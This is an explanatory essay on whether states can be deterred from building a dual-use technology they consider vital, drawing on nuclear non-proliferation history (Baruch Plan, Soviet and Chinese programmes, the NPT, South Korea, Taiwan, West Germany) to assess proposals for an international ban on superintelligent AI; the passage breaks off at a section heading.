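# Whether states can be deterred from developing a dual-use technology they see as strategically vital

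## The question and how to read the evidence

Deterrence means persuading someone not to do something by changing what they expect to gain or lose by it. Governments use it mostly to prevent attacks, but since the 1940s they have also tried to deter one another from acquiring certain weapons, especially nuclear weapons. That history is relevant to a current dispute about artificial intelligence (AI).

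The dispute concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the call. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act before another "warning shot". According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, most critics argue that such a ban is not feasible. They reason that if the United States stops and China continues, the United States falls behind, so each state does better by carrying on.

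Most states able to build nuclear weapons have not built them. This is the best short answer to the critics' claim, which in its strongest form is that states do not give up what they think is vital, because no penalty an outsider can impose is as bad as being at a rival's mercy.

American leaders talk about AI as if it were vital. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at the level of the most competent humans. These researchers do not think China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. A judgement that a state saw a weapon as vital has to rest on evidence from before the outcome, such as what leaders said in private and what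 hardship they accepted to keep a programme going. If giving up the weapon were itself taken as proof that the state had not thought it vital, no evidence could count against the claim that states cannot be deterred from developing what they see as vital.

### Dual-use technology and its chokepoints

Nuclear technology and AI are both dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. Similarly, a rocket that launches a satellite can also carry a warhead. Anyone who wants to prohibit only the military use needs a way to distinguish it from the civilian one, and preferably a scarce input to control.

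Uranium for reactors and uranium for bombs differ in their share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and a bomb normally needs around 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas so that the heavier isotope drifts outward. The same centrifuges can produce both grades, and reaching reactor grade takes well over half of the work of reaching bomb grade. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and can be extracted in a reprocessing plant.

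To build a usable weapon, a state must get fissile material, make it into a bomb, and fit the bomb to a missile or some other carrier. The first step is by far the hardest, as the political scientist Fuhrmann (2024) explained in a lecture, and a state with either kind of plant is past it. *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann's earlier study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, found that even civilian help such as training scientists or supplying research reactors made recipients more likely to pursue weapons.

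The scarce input for AI is computing power, or compute. Training a large model means adjusting billions of numerical settings using enormous quantities of data, which takes many thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Very few firms can make the most advanced of these chips, which makes them a chokepoint. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers treat the chip supply chain as the counterpart of fissile material. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that "non-proliferation" in AI governance typically refers to chips, for instance to export controls on them.

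Robichaud drew the same comparison in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023 and noted a weakness in it. Inspectors can locate a large computing cluster, but they can't easily tell whether its owners are using it for good or ill. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90 percent has some evidence of its intended use, but chips have no enrichment level to measure.

### Which states count as able

A latent state has the means to build a weapon quickly but has not built one. Japan, with its large nuclear energy industry, is the standard example. The claim that most states able to build a weapon have abstained rests on counts of latent states, which depend on the definition of latency.

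In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) count 32 states that at some time had a working enrichment or reprocessing capability. Ten of them obtained nuclear weapons. Of the other 22, 17 had a weapons programme at some point and five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) had only energy programmes. Some of this coding is open to argument, because Robichaud lists Canada among the early countries that seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons.

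The share of states that abstained from nuclear weapons depends on whether the count includes those that only ever worked at laboratory scale. In Fuhrmann's data, as Lodgaard summarises them in a review, 13 states reached only partial latency (gram quantities of fissile material), ten reached full latency (enough for at least one bomb) without arming, and another ten armed themselves. Of all 33, 23 never armed. Of the 20 that could make enough material for a bomb, only half abstained. But this stricter count is also flawed, because an industrial country that decided early against the bomb had less reason to build a full-scale plant. The count therefore leaves out some states because they abstained.

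### Four things "deterred" can mean

People who disagree about whether states can be deterred are often counting different outcomes.

- **Never starting.** Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries at least explored a nuclear weapons programme and 17 launched one. That leaves 14 that looked and went no further.
- **Stopping.** Seven of Bleek's 17 never acquired a deliverable weapon (not all by choice: UN inspectors destroyed Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War). South Africa did acquire weapons, and later dismantled all six.
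- **Being slowed.** The programme continues, but later and at greater expense. Export controls on nuclear equipment often have this effect on a determined government.
- **Halting just short of the weapon.** The state keeps the plants and the people that would let it finish later.

The value of a delay depends on the government's aim. Two years may be decisive if it wants to stay ahead of a rival, but if it wants nobody to build the technology, the delay helps only if it allows time for an event such as a change of leadership or a treaty, and that event occurs.

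Halting short of a weapon is the hardest outcome to score, because a prohibition on weapons has held but the state may be only months from having one. A Carnegie Endowment (2017) analysis describes proliferation as a continuum of capabilities, whereas the older habit was to treat states as either armed or not. Governments have learned to exploit the middle of that range. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, cites Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, a former president of Iran, who said in 2005 that an attack on Iran would be "foolhardy" once it had mastered the fuel cycle. The comparable position in AI would be a state that has the chips and researchers for a superintelligence project but has not begun one.

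### Punishment, denial and assurance

*The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann 2024) uses everyday examples to explain the two main ways to deter. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a penalty if the other side acts, as police do when they fine drivers for speeding. Deterrence by denial means making the act less likely to succeed, as a homeowner does by installing a security system.

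Against a weapons programme, punishment usually means sanctions. Denial means withholding or destroying what the programme needs. It includes export controls and preventive strikes, which are attacks meant to stop a rival from acquiring a capability it does not yet have. Denial can work even if the government still wants the weapon, because it may be unable to get the parts.

Assurance is a credible promise that a state which holds back will not suffer for it. Many writers on deterrence leave it implicit. Fuhrmann takes the point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person also hears "And if you stop I won't". Assurance failed in Iraq, which dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 war but remained under sanctions, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) recounts. In 2003 the United States overthrew its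 government, largely in the mistaken belief that the programmes were still active. A state may also fear that its rivals will carry on while it holds back. Reassuring it requires verification, which lets parties check that others are keeping an agreement.

### The decision as an inequality

A small inequality shows how these pieces fit together. It is a simplification, and the numbers that follow are invented. A state goes ahead with a programme if

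p(B + rL) > C + qS

Here p is the chance that the programme succeeds, and B is the benefit if it does; r is the chance that a rival gets the technology, and L is the state's loss if that happens and it has nothing to match it. C is the programme's cost, q is the chance of punishment, and S is the severity of the punishment.

The rL term sits inside the bracket because success also protects the state against its rival. A state that holds back expects to lose rL, while one that tries expects to lose only (1 − p)rL, because it can match its rival if it succeeds. Trying therefore reduces the expected loss by prL. On the right-hand side, the severity of the punishment is multiplied by its probability, so an unlikely threat can deter if the punishment is severe enough, as Fuhrmann notes.

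Take p = 0.6, C = 20 and S = 50 throughout.

| Situation | Left side | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B = 100, no rival (r = 0) | 60 | at least 0.8 |
| A security guarantee cuts B to 50, no rival | 30 | at least 0.2 |
| B = 100, r = 0.5, L = 100 | 90 | none is enough |

A 0.8 chance of sanctions is hard to achieve. *The Closing Window* (2026), on restraint in AI, points out that states must believe both that others will detect a violation and that consequences will follow. For the combined chance to reach 0.8, each has to be about 90 percent likely. If an ally promises to defend the state, a 0.2 chance of sanctions is enough, because the state has less need for a bomb of its own.

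The bottom row illustrates the critics' argument. Even certain punishment brings the right side only to 70, below the 90 on the left. L could also be much larger than 100. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state facing a rival's decisive advantage in AI might consider the risk of nuclear war worth taking to prevent it.

Deterrence can still work in the bottom row. If punishment is only an even chance, the right side is 45, and denial that halves p to 0.3 lowers the left side to 45, which is just enough. If punishment is certain, deterrence succeeds once a verified agreement lowers r to about 0.17 or less. Failed assurance makes deterrence harder. In the top row, if the state expects a 0.3 chance of punishment even when it holds back, a threat of 0.8 adds only 0.5 to its risk. The right side is then 45 instead of 60, and the state goes ahead.

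The inequality treats r as fixed, although one state's programme may well prompt another's. It also leaves out any harm the technology might do to the state that builds it, which Roussel and colleagues concentrate on. In their two-state model, racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both states, and both prefer to pause if they consider that catastrophe bad enough relative to the prize. They think the room for this is limited at present but growing. In the bottom row, where punishment is certain, an extra 15 percent chance of catastrophe would close the gap if the state put the harm at about 133, a third more than the benefit. But only extra risk counts, so a state that expects its rival to cause the same catastrophe regardless has much less reason to hold back.

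### The selection effect

The evidence on threats comes from historical cases, but the threats themselves affect which cases occur. Suppose that 20 governments are considering a weapon and a rich power threatens sanctions against any that start. Fifteen depend on its trade and drop the idea. The other five trade little with it and go ahead. The rich power sanctions all five, and one gives up. A list of sanctioned states will show one success in five, even though 16 of the 20 governments have no programme. This distortion is called a selection effect, and it arises because the cases we can observe are not typical. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that it has hidden most of what American sanctions achieved against nuclear programmes.

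Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) makes the general point through a dispute over military threats. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had found that threats made during a crisis to protect a third country succeeded in 34 of 58 cases. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only ten as real tests of deterrence, and found at most two successes. Fearon argues that a government that starts a crisis when it already expects its opponent to fight is unusually determined, so the most believable threats made during crises should fail most often. Lebow and Stein had excluded the cases with unconvincing threats, which left those where deterrence was least likely to succeed.

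Fearon separates general deterrence, which prevents a challenge from arising, from immediate deterrence, which comes after a challenge has arisen. The same distinction applies to states that never start a weapons programme and states that start one but later stop. So a poor record of stopping programmes is weak evidence about how many governments never started one.

A government that chose not to develop the technology was not necessarily deterred. If ten of the fifteen governments that dropped the idea had no serious enemy and would have dropped it anyway, the threat made the difference in at most five cases. Outcomes alone don't show which governments were deterred. Identifying them requires documents showing why each government decided as it did, or a comparison between governments that were exposed to the threat and similar ones that were not.

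## The Soviet Union and China: great powers that built the bomb anyway

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and in 1946 it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the offer on 14 June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect the rest. It would spread its plants around the world so that no one country held most of them. Violators would be punished swiftly, and no great power could use its UN veto to block the punishment.

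Baruch insisted that no state be able to veto its punishment for breaking the treaty. In his speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reprints, he warned that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". It may also have been unnecessary, since other states could go to war against a violator whatever the UN's voting rules, as Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out.

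### Inspection first or disarmament first

The two sides disagreed more deeply about the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system of control was working. Five days after Baruch presented his plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would ban nuclear weapons, and states would destroy their existing ones within three months of its coming into force. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

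Whether inspection or American disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that under Baruch's order the Americans could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up little. Wallace compared it to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Inspectors would also have found the sites American bombers would need to hit in a preventive strike.

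Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. The United States was demobilising its army at the time and, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, would not give up the bomb without adequate controls while Soviet troops threatened Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have been thorough enough to satisfy the Americans without seeming a mortal danger to Soviet leaders.

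A better sequence might not have mattered, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. His cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show that he took care over the wording of Soviet proposals, and in November 1946 he even approved one for permanent international inspection. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway cautions that this doesn't mean Stalin thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Stalin also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, so he needed a counterproposal that sounded reasonable.

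The Americans were hardly more sincere. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 Truman's administration had lost any hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet veto in the Security Council stopped the plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his.

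### The Soviet test and the case for preventive war

Stalin had a ruined country to rebuild, yet his bomb programme cost more than the American one, by one historian's estimate, which Zaidi and Dafoe cite. That is good evidence that he saw the bomb as vital. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, helped him by passing on its secrets. The US government also helped by publishing a semi-technical history of the project in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

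American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, thought Soviet industry was too crude and Soviet uranium ore too poor to produce a bomb quickly, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably hold until 1956. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive debris from the test, but the Modern War Institute recounts that some senior officials still did not want to believe it had happened.

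Some Americans, including Curtis LeMay and several other generals, argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it built the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attack on its nuclear sites. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced postwar planning, but that leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first conflicted with a strong American ideal.

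The practical objections to a preventive attack were at least as strong. The United States had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where most of the targets were. An attack would probably have started a general war in which the Red Army occupied much of Europe for a year or more, and the American public was tired of war. In April 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb, the government strategy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war because a first blow probably would not force the Soviet Union to surrender and many Americans would find it repugnant.

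Poor intelligence restrained the Americans, who could not plan an effective strike without knowing where the Soviet plants were, and saw no hurry because they did not know how far the programme had got. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible information about Soviet progress might have given the advocates of war a rallying point.

### China loses its supplier

Mao Zedong authorised a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, a study of the American response based on declassified files, Burr and Richelson (2000) note that a second crisis in 1958, and the nuclear weapons the United States deployed on Taiwan to deter him, persuaded Mao that he had been right. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records, American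 officials accepted in a State Department study of October 1963 that a bomb would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack.

The Soviet Union at first helped China. It agreed to assist with a plutonium complex and promised a sample bomb, but the arrangement began to break down in June 1959, and in 1960 Soviet leaders withdrew their experts. The Soviet Union had delivered neither the bomb nor any of the key components for the complex.

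China lost its only supplier when the Soviet Union withdrew its help, but the programme continued. In 1963 the plutonium reactor was still years from operating. China's engineers instead made their first bomb from uranium, which they enriched at a plant in Lanzhou begun in 1958. A research site with a Soviet-supplied reactor produced ten tons of the uranium compound that the plant needed, so China still benefited from Soviet help after the withdrawal. The Lanzhou plant produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964.

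### American plans for a strike

President John F. Kennedy feared the Chinese bomb more than most of his officials did. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA director that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". The head of the US arms control agency later recalled Kennedy musing about an "anonymous airplane" that might destroy China's nuclear plants.

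In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, submitted a list of ways to put pressure on China, including propaganda, sabotage, a blockade, air strikes, and a tactical nuclear weapon on a single target. But LeMay, by now their acting chairman, advised that overt force was "unrealistic". China might retaliate, and it might not comply with a nuclear test ban signed under pressure. The chiefs thought Soviet support could decide whether China escalated or gave in.

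In July 1963 Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy to the test-ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev declined, saying that a China with the bomb would be "more restrained". He still hoped to repair relations with Mao, and he would have lost standing with communists everywhere if word got out that he had discussed an attack on a fellow communist state. Soviet diplomats also objected to an American plan for a NATO nuclear force in which West Germany would have a say. Kennedy was willing to consider dropping the plan as part of a deal, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, opposed that.

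Taiwan was more willing, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, its leader's son, asked the Americans to fly his commandos to the nuclear sites. Kennedy doubted that aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach Baotou without being shot down. Baotou would have been a poor target anyway, because it did not have the plutonium reactor that American analysts believed was there.

No civilian official had yet worked through what a strike would involve. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in a study he finished in April 1964. Burr and Richelson describe the four methods he considered:

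| Method | Johnson's main objection |
| --- | --- |
| American air attack | It would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely |
| Taiwanese air attack | Taiwan lacked the means, and the United States could not hide its help |
| Sabotage by agents inside China | The United States had no such agents |
| Air-dropped Taiwanese sabotage team | A hundred men could do great damage but not destroy a whole site |

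Johnson thought that even a successful strike would delay China's programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. He also doubted that a strike was necessary. The United States could devastate China, and China would be unable to do the same in return for the foreseeable future, so he expected a few Chinese bombs to leave the balance of power in Asia unchanged. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later criticised this reasoning. He argued that losing two or three of its largest cities would hurt the United States far more than such a loss would hurt China, and that Johnson had underestimated how much a strike would discourage other countries from seeking the bomb.

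On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that it was better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral" military action, but he agreed to ask the Soviet Union once more about acting together. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China tested its bomb on 16 October. In late August the CIA had predicted that China would not test before the end of the year, but it had based that estimate on China's plutonium supply, and debris from the test showed that the bomb used uranium.

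Bundy wrote in 1988 that discussion of action against China's nuclear program had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But the files show that the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack in December 1963. Historians still disagree about how far Kennedy intended to go, and he died before Robert Johnson had set out the drawbacks of an attack.

### Whether great powers are beyond coercion

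A common lesson from these cases is that nobody can force a great power to forgo a weapon it wants. It can scatter its plants over a large territory and keep their locations secret, and an attacker has to expect retaliation. In the early 1960s the United States also had little economic leverage over China, because it neither recognised the Chinese government nor traded with it.

No American president gave Stalin or Mao an ultimatum over the bomb. Kennedy came closest in August 1963, when he said publicly that he wanted to take "some steps" against China's nuclear prospects. In September 1964 William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China foil an attack and give it a justification for the bomb. The two cases therefore provide little evidence of how a great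 power responds to an explicit threat, though they help explain why governments seldom make one. In the earlier inequality's terms, the punishment could have been severe, but its probability was low because carrying it out would have been so damaging to the United States.

American leaders also came to think they could tolerate a nuclear-armed rival. In the 1940s they overestimated their lead over the Soviet Union, and by 1964 many officials expected a nuclear China to be cautious, which it largely was. A government that found a rival's weapon intolerable might accept more risk to stop it. Soviet leaders threatened China's nuclear forces in August 1969, during fighting on their border, though Burr and Richelson leave open whether they meant it. China had been a nuclear power for about five years by then and kept its weapons.

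### What could have changed the decisions

The other explanation is that nobody offered either country a bargain worth taking. This is clearly true of China. The Joint Chiefs' 1963 study mentioned threats and also incentives, including more trade, food aid and membership of international organisations. But the United States never offered these in exchange for China giving up the bomb, and it continued to oppose China's admission to the UN. To meet Mao's main worry, an offer would have had to address American nuclear weapons in the region, above all those on Taiwan. He might still have refused, because he also wanted the prestige of a nuclear power and had just seen how unreliable an ally's nuclear help could be.

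The argument is weaker for the Soviet Union. Baruch's offer was lopsided, but Stalin's programme was under way before he heard it, and Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have been enough. They suggest that stopping the programme might have required much larger changes, such as Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor, a Soviet Union that matched the United States in nuclear and conventional forces and so could exchange equal concessions, or a successful American strike.

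The Soviet Union and China were each deciding whether to match a rival that already had the bomb. No agreement could have spared them a nuclear-armed enemy unless the United States disarmed. Neither case shows what rivals would do about a weapon that none of them had built yet.

### Limits between armed rivals

Once both superpowers had large arsenals, they did accept limits. Their 1963 Moscow treaty ended their nuclear tests in the atmosphere, though not underground, and they later worked together on the NPT to stop other countries from getting the bomb. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's long-range missiles. Each could have two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut this to one site.

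The treaty rested on the argument that a country able to shoot down most incoming missiles might risk striking first, because it would have less to fear from retaliation, and that its rival would then build more missiles to get through. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when the Americans put it to him in 1967, insisting that defence was harmless, but his government signed the treaty five years later.

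Verification was far easier than it would have been in 1946. A missile defence needs large radars that take years to build and are visible from satellites, so neither side had to let inspectors in. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

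The superpowers arguably gave up little in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because missile defence was expensive and worked badly. They kept adding warheads throughout the 1970s. The treaty is better evidence that rivals can limit a technology when each keeps the power to retaliate and can monitor the other from outside its borders. It lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against smaller nuclear powers.

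## South Korea, Taiwan and the countries that never built a bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Robichaud recounts in Asterisk that Kennedy based the warning on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might have the bomb by 1973. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built one, while Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not.

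Kennedy was nearly right about how many countries would be able to build a bomb, since about two dozen have some latent ability to build one today, but he was wrong about how many would do it. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, puts the average pace at one new nuclear power every seven years. The most recent was North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006. Most of the countries that abstained were far weaker than the Soviet Union or China, and many relied on the United States for their defence. Their cases test whether threats work on a state that has a lot to lose.

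### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most countries made their promise to abstain by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They may keep their weapons but may not help anyone else get them. Every other member promises not to acquire any, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear material. In exchange, it may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from other members, and the five nuclear powers agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline.

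For a country with no nuclear-armed enemy, the main gain from the treaty was probably that its neighbours signed it too. If they all forgo the bomb and accept inspections, each has less reason to fear that a rival will get it first. The treaty therefore lowers r in the earlier inequality.

The treaty was weak to begin with. France and China stayed out until 1992, and several countries with weapons programmes, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, also stayed out for many years. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. Inspectors checked only what a government declared. A member could lawfully build enrichment and reprocessing plants, and could leave on three months' notice. Robichaud compares the early NPT to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". It became more of a barrier after 1974, when India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada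 had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed common rules on what they would sell and under what inspections.

The nuclear powers have done less to keep their promise to disarm than their other promises under the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended. Other members complain about this at the treaty's review conferences, which often end without an agreed statement, as those of 2015 and 2022 did. In 2017 many of them negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone. But only North Korea has left the NPT, and Miller finds that American policy on disarmament had little influence on whether key countries committed to non-proliferation. They seem to have abstained mostly for other reasons.

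### South Korea and the French plant

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme even though the United States had promised to defend his country and kept troops there. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided, over his strong objections, to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 soldiers. Park had also seen the United States respond cautiously to crises with North Korea in 1968 and 1969. He feared that it would abandon South Korea if its wider interests required it. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites research by the historian Se Young Jang, who considers the troop withdrawal a major cause of Park's decision to start the programme.

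South Korea chose the plutonium route. It negotiated with a French company for a pilot reprocessing plant and asked Canada for a research reactor of the type India had used. American diplomats began to discover the program in the autumn of 1974. Park had reportedly told Korean journalists that his scientists were to build bombs by 1977. American intelligence at first thought South Korea could have a bomb by 1980. A study in January 1975 estimated that it could have both bombs and missiles within ten years.

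The United States started by lobbying the suppliers. Canada was negotiating to sell South Korea power reactors and made ratification of the NPT a condition. Park approved ratification in March 1975, and South Korea ratified the treaty that spring, but the programme continued. The Carnegie Endowment found that South Korean officials went on negotiating for the French plant and still thought they could get the Canadian research reactor. Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative at the IAEA, told the Americans that there "wasn't much money in reprocessing sales" and that France would not object if South Korea cancelled, as long as somebody reimbursed the company for its costs.

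South Korea itself was harder to persuade. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a 1975 memorandum from Lodal and Elliott to the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, set out what the embassy should tell the Koreans. The message was that reprocessing could jeopardise American nuclear assistance, particularly a pending loan from the US Export-Import Bank for Kori-2, South Korea's second American-built power reactor. On 8 September the acting foreign minister refused to cancel the reprocessing plant. He insisted that it was for research and complained that Japan was doing the same.

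American officials then debated how hard to push, according to memos and cables published by the National Security Archive. One memo proposed a warning that the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2 if the plant went ahead. The warning was believable because members of Congress had already postponed hearings on the loan, according to a State Department cable, and the fuel licence for the first reactor was also in doubt. According to another memo, acquiring the plant could weaken American support for defending South Korea. But an American diplomat who was reluctant to force a major confrontation with Park argued in a cable that South Korea was a long way from a bomb and that the United States could monitor the plant.

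In October the South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to make weapons material. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador admitted this point was "devastating", and that his government might have to cancel the plant if the Americans insisted. South Korea gave it up early in 1976 and formally suspended the weapons programme in December. The Americans had taken care not to humiliate Park in public and had offered him continued nuclear cooperation.

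Park wanted a bomb in case the United States left, so the United States could put unusually strong pressure on him by threatening to leave if he built one. Only a protector can make that threat. Denying South Korea the technology also mattered, because without the French plant and the Canadian reactor it would have had to build its own. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, stress that the affair was never just between South Korea and the United States. It is hard to say how much each kind of pressure contributed, because nobody is sure what became of Park's papers after his assassination in 1979, and historians know his reasoning mainly from American documents and interviews with former officials.

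### Taiwan's promises and a defector

China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, and Taiwan's military doubted that American nuclear forces would deter an attack from the mainland. The military controlled the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, which secretly developed a small reprocessing laboratory and acquired a research reactor, according to an account summarised by the National Security Archive. Some people in the government disagreed, including Wu Ta-You, President Chiang Kai-shek's science adviser, who helped to weaken the military's plans but could not stop them.

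In the summer of 1976, the Ford administration learned that Taiwan was talking to European firms about reprocessing equipment. After an American protest, Taiwan's foreign ministry declared that it would have nothing more to do with reprocessing. The following January, inspectors from the United States and the IAEA found that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal an exit port in the reactor's fuel pond, through which staff could have removed fuel rods for secret reprocessing (Carnegie Endowment, 2007).

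The United States now demanded that the institute turn to research useful for producing power, and the premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, accepted this in April 1977. In 1978 American monitors picked up signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and the United States protested again. Chiang replied that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons (National Security Archive, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). Taiwan could hardly ignore the protests, because it depended on the United States for its power reactors and most of its weapons, but it could still make a promise and then break it.

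By the late 1980s the institute was again working towards plutonium separation, but this time the Americans had an informant inside, a nuclear engineer and army officer named Chang Hsien-yi. Chang had taken his doctorate in Tennessee and returned to Taiwan in 1977, where he led work on computer codes for simulating nuclear explosions. ABC 17 News reports his account of a call in 1969 or 1970 from a man who said he was in the nuclear power business and whom Chang later understood to be from the CIA. Chang fled to the United States in January 1988. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died within days, and his successor, Lee Teng-hui, accepted American demands to shut down the research reactor and end the work on plutonium.

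Taiwan had less protection in 1988 than in 1976, because the United States had recognised the government in Beijing in 1979 and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan a year later. Taiwan still backed down, so a formal guarantee can't be the whole explanation. Julia Macdonald, writing in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable XI-9*, a set of reviews of a later book by Miller, suggests two possible reasons for Taiwan's earlier cheating. It may have believed the American threats but expected to be abandoned even if it complied, or it may have thought it could keep the work hidden. The first would be a failure of assurance and the second a failure of verification, and an informant could fix only the second.

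### West Germany

West Germany renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954 and signed the NPT in 1969. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy finds that West German leaders persistently doubted the American nuclear guarantee and wanted their own nuclear deterrent, and that the United States compelled them to give up the idea by threatening to withdraw its military protection. He disputes the common explanation that the guarantee made a German bomb unnecessary.

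In Gerzhoy's account, the threat worked under two conditions. West Germany could not defend itself against the Soviet Union without the United States, and American leaders made clear they would stay if it complied. The second condition applies Schelling's "And if you stop I won't" to an alliance. A security guarantee can reduce a state's desire for a bomb, and it also lets the guarantor threaten to withdraw it.

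### Miller's test of sanctions

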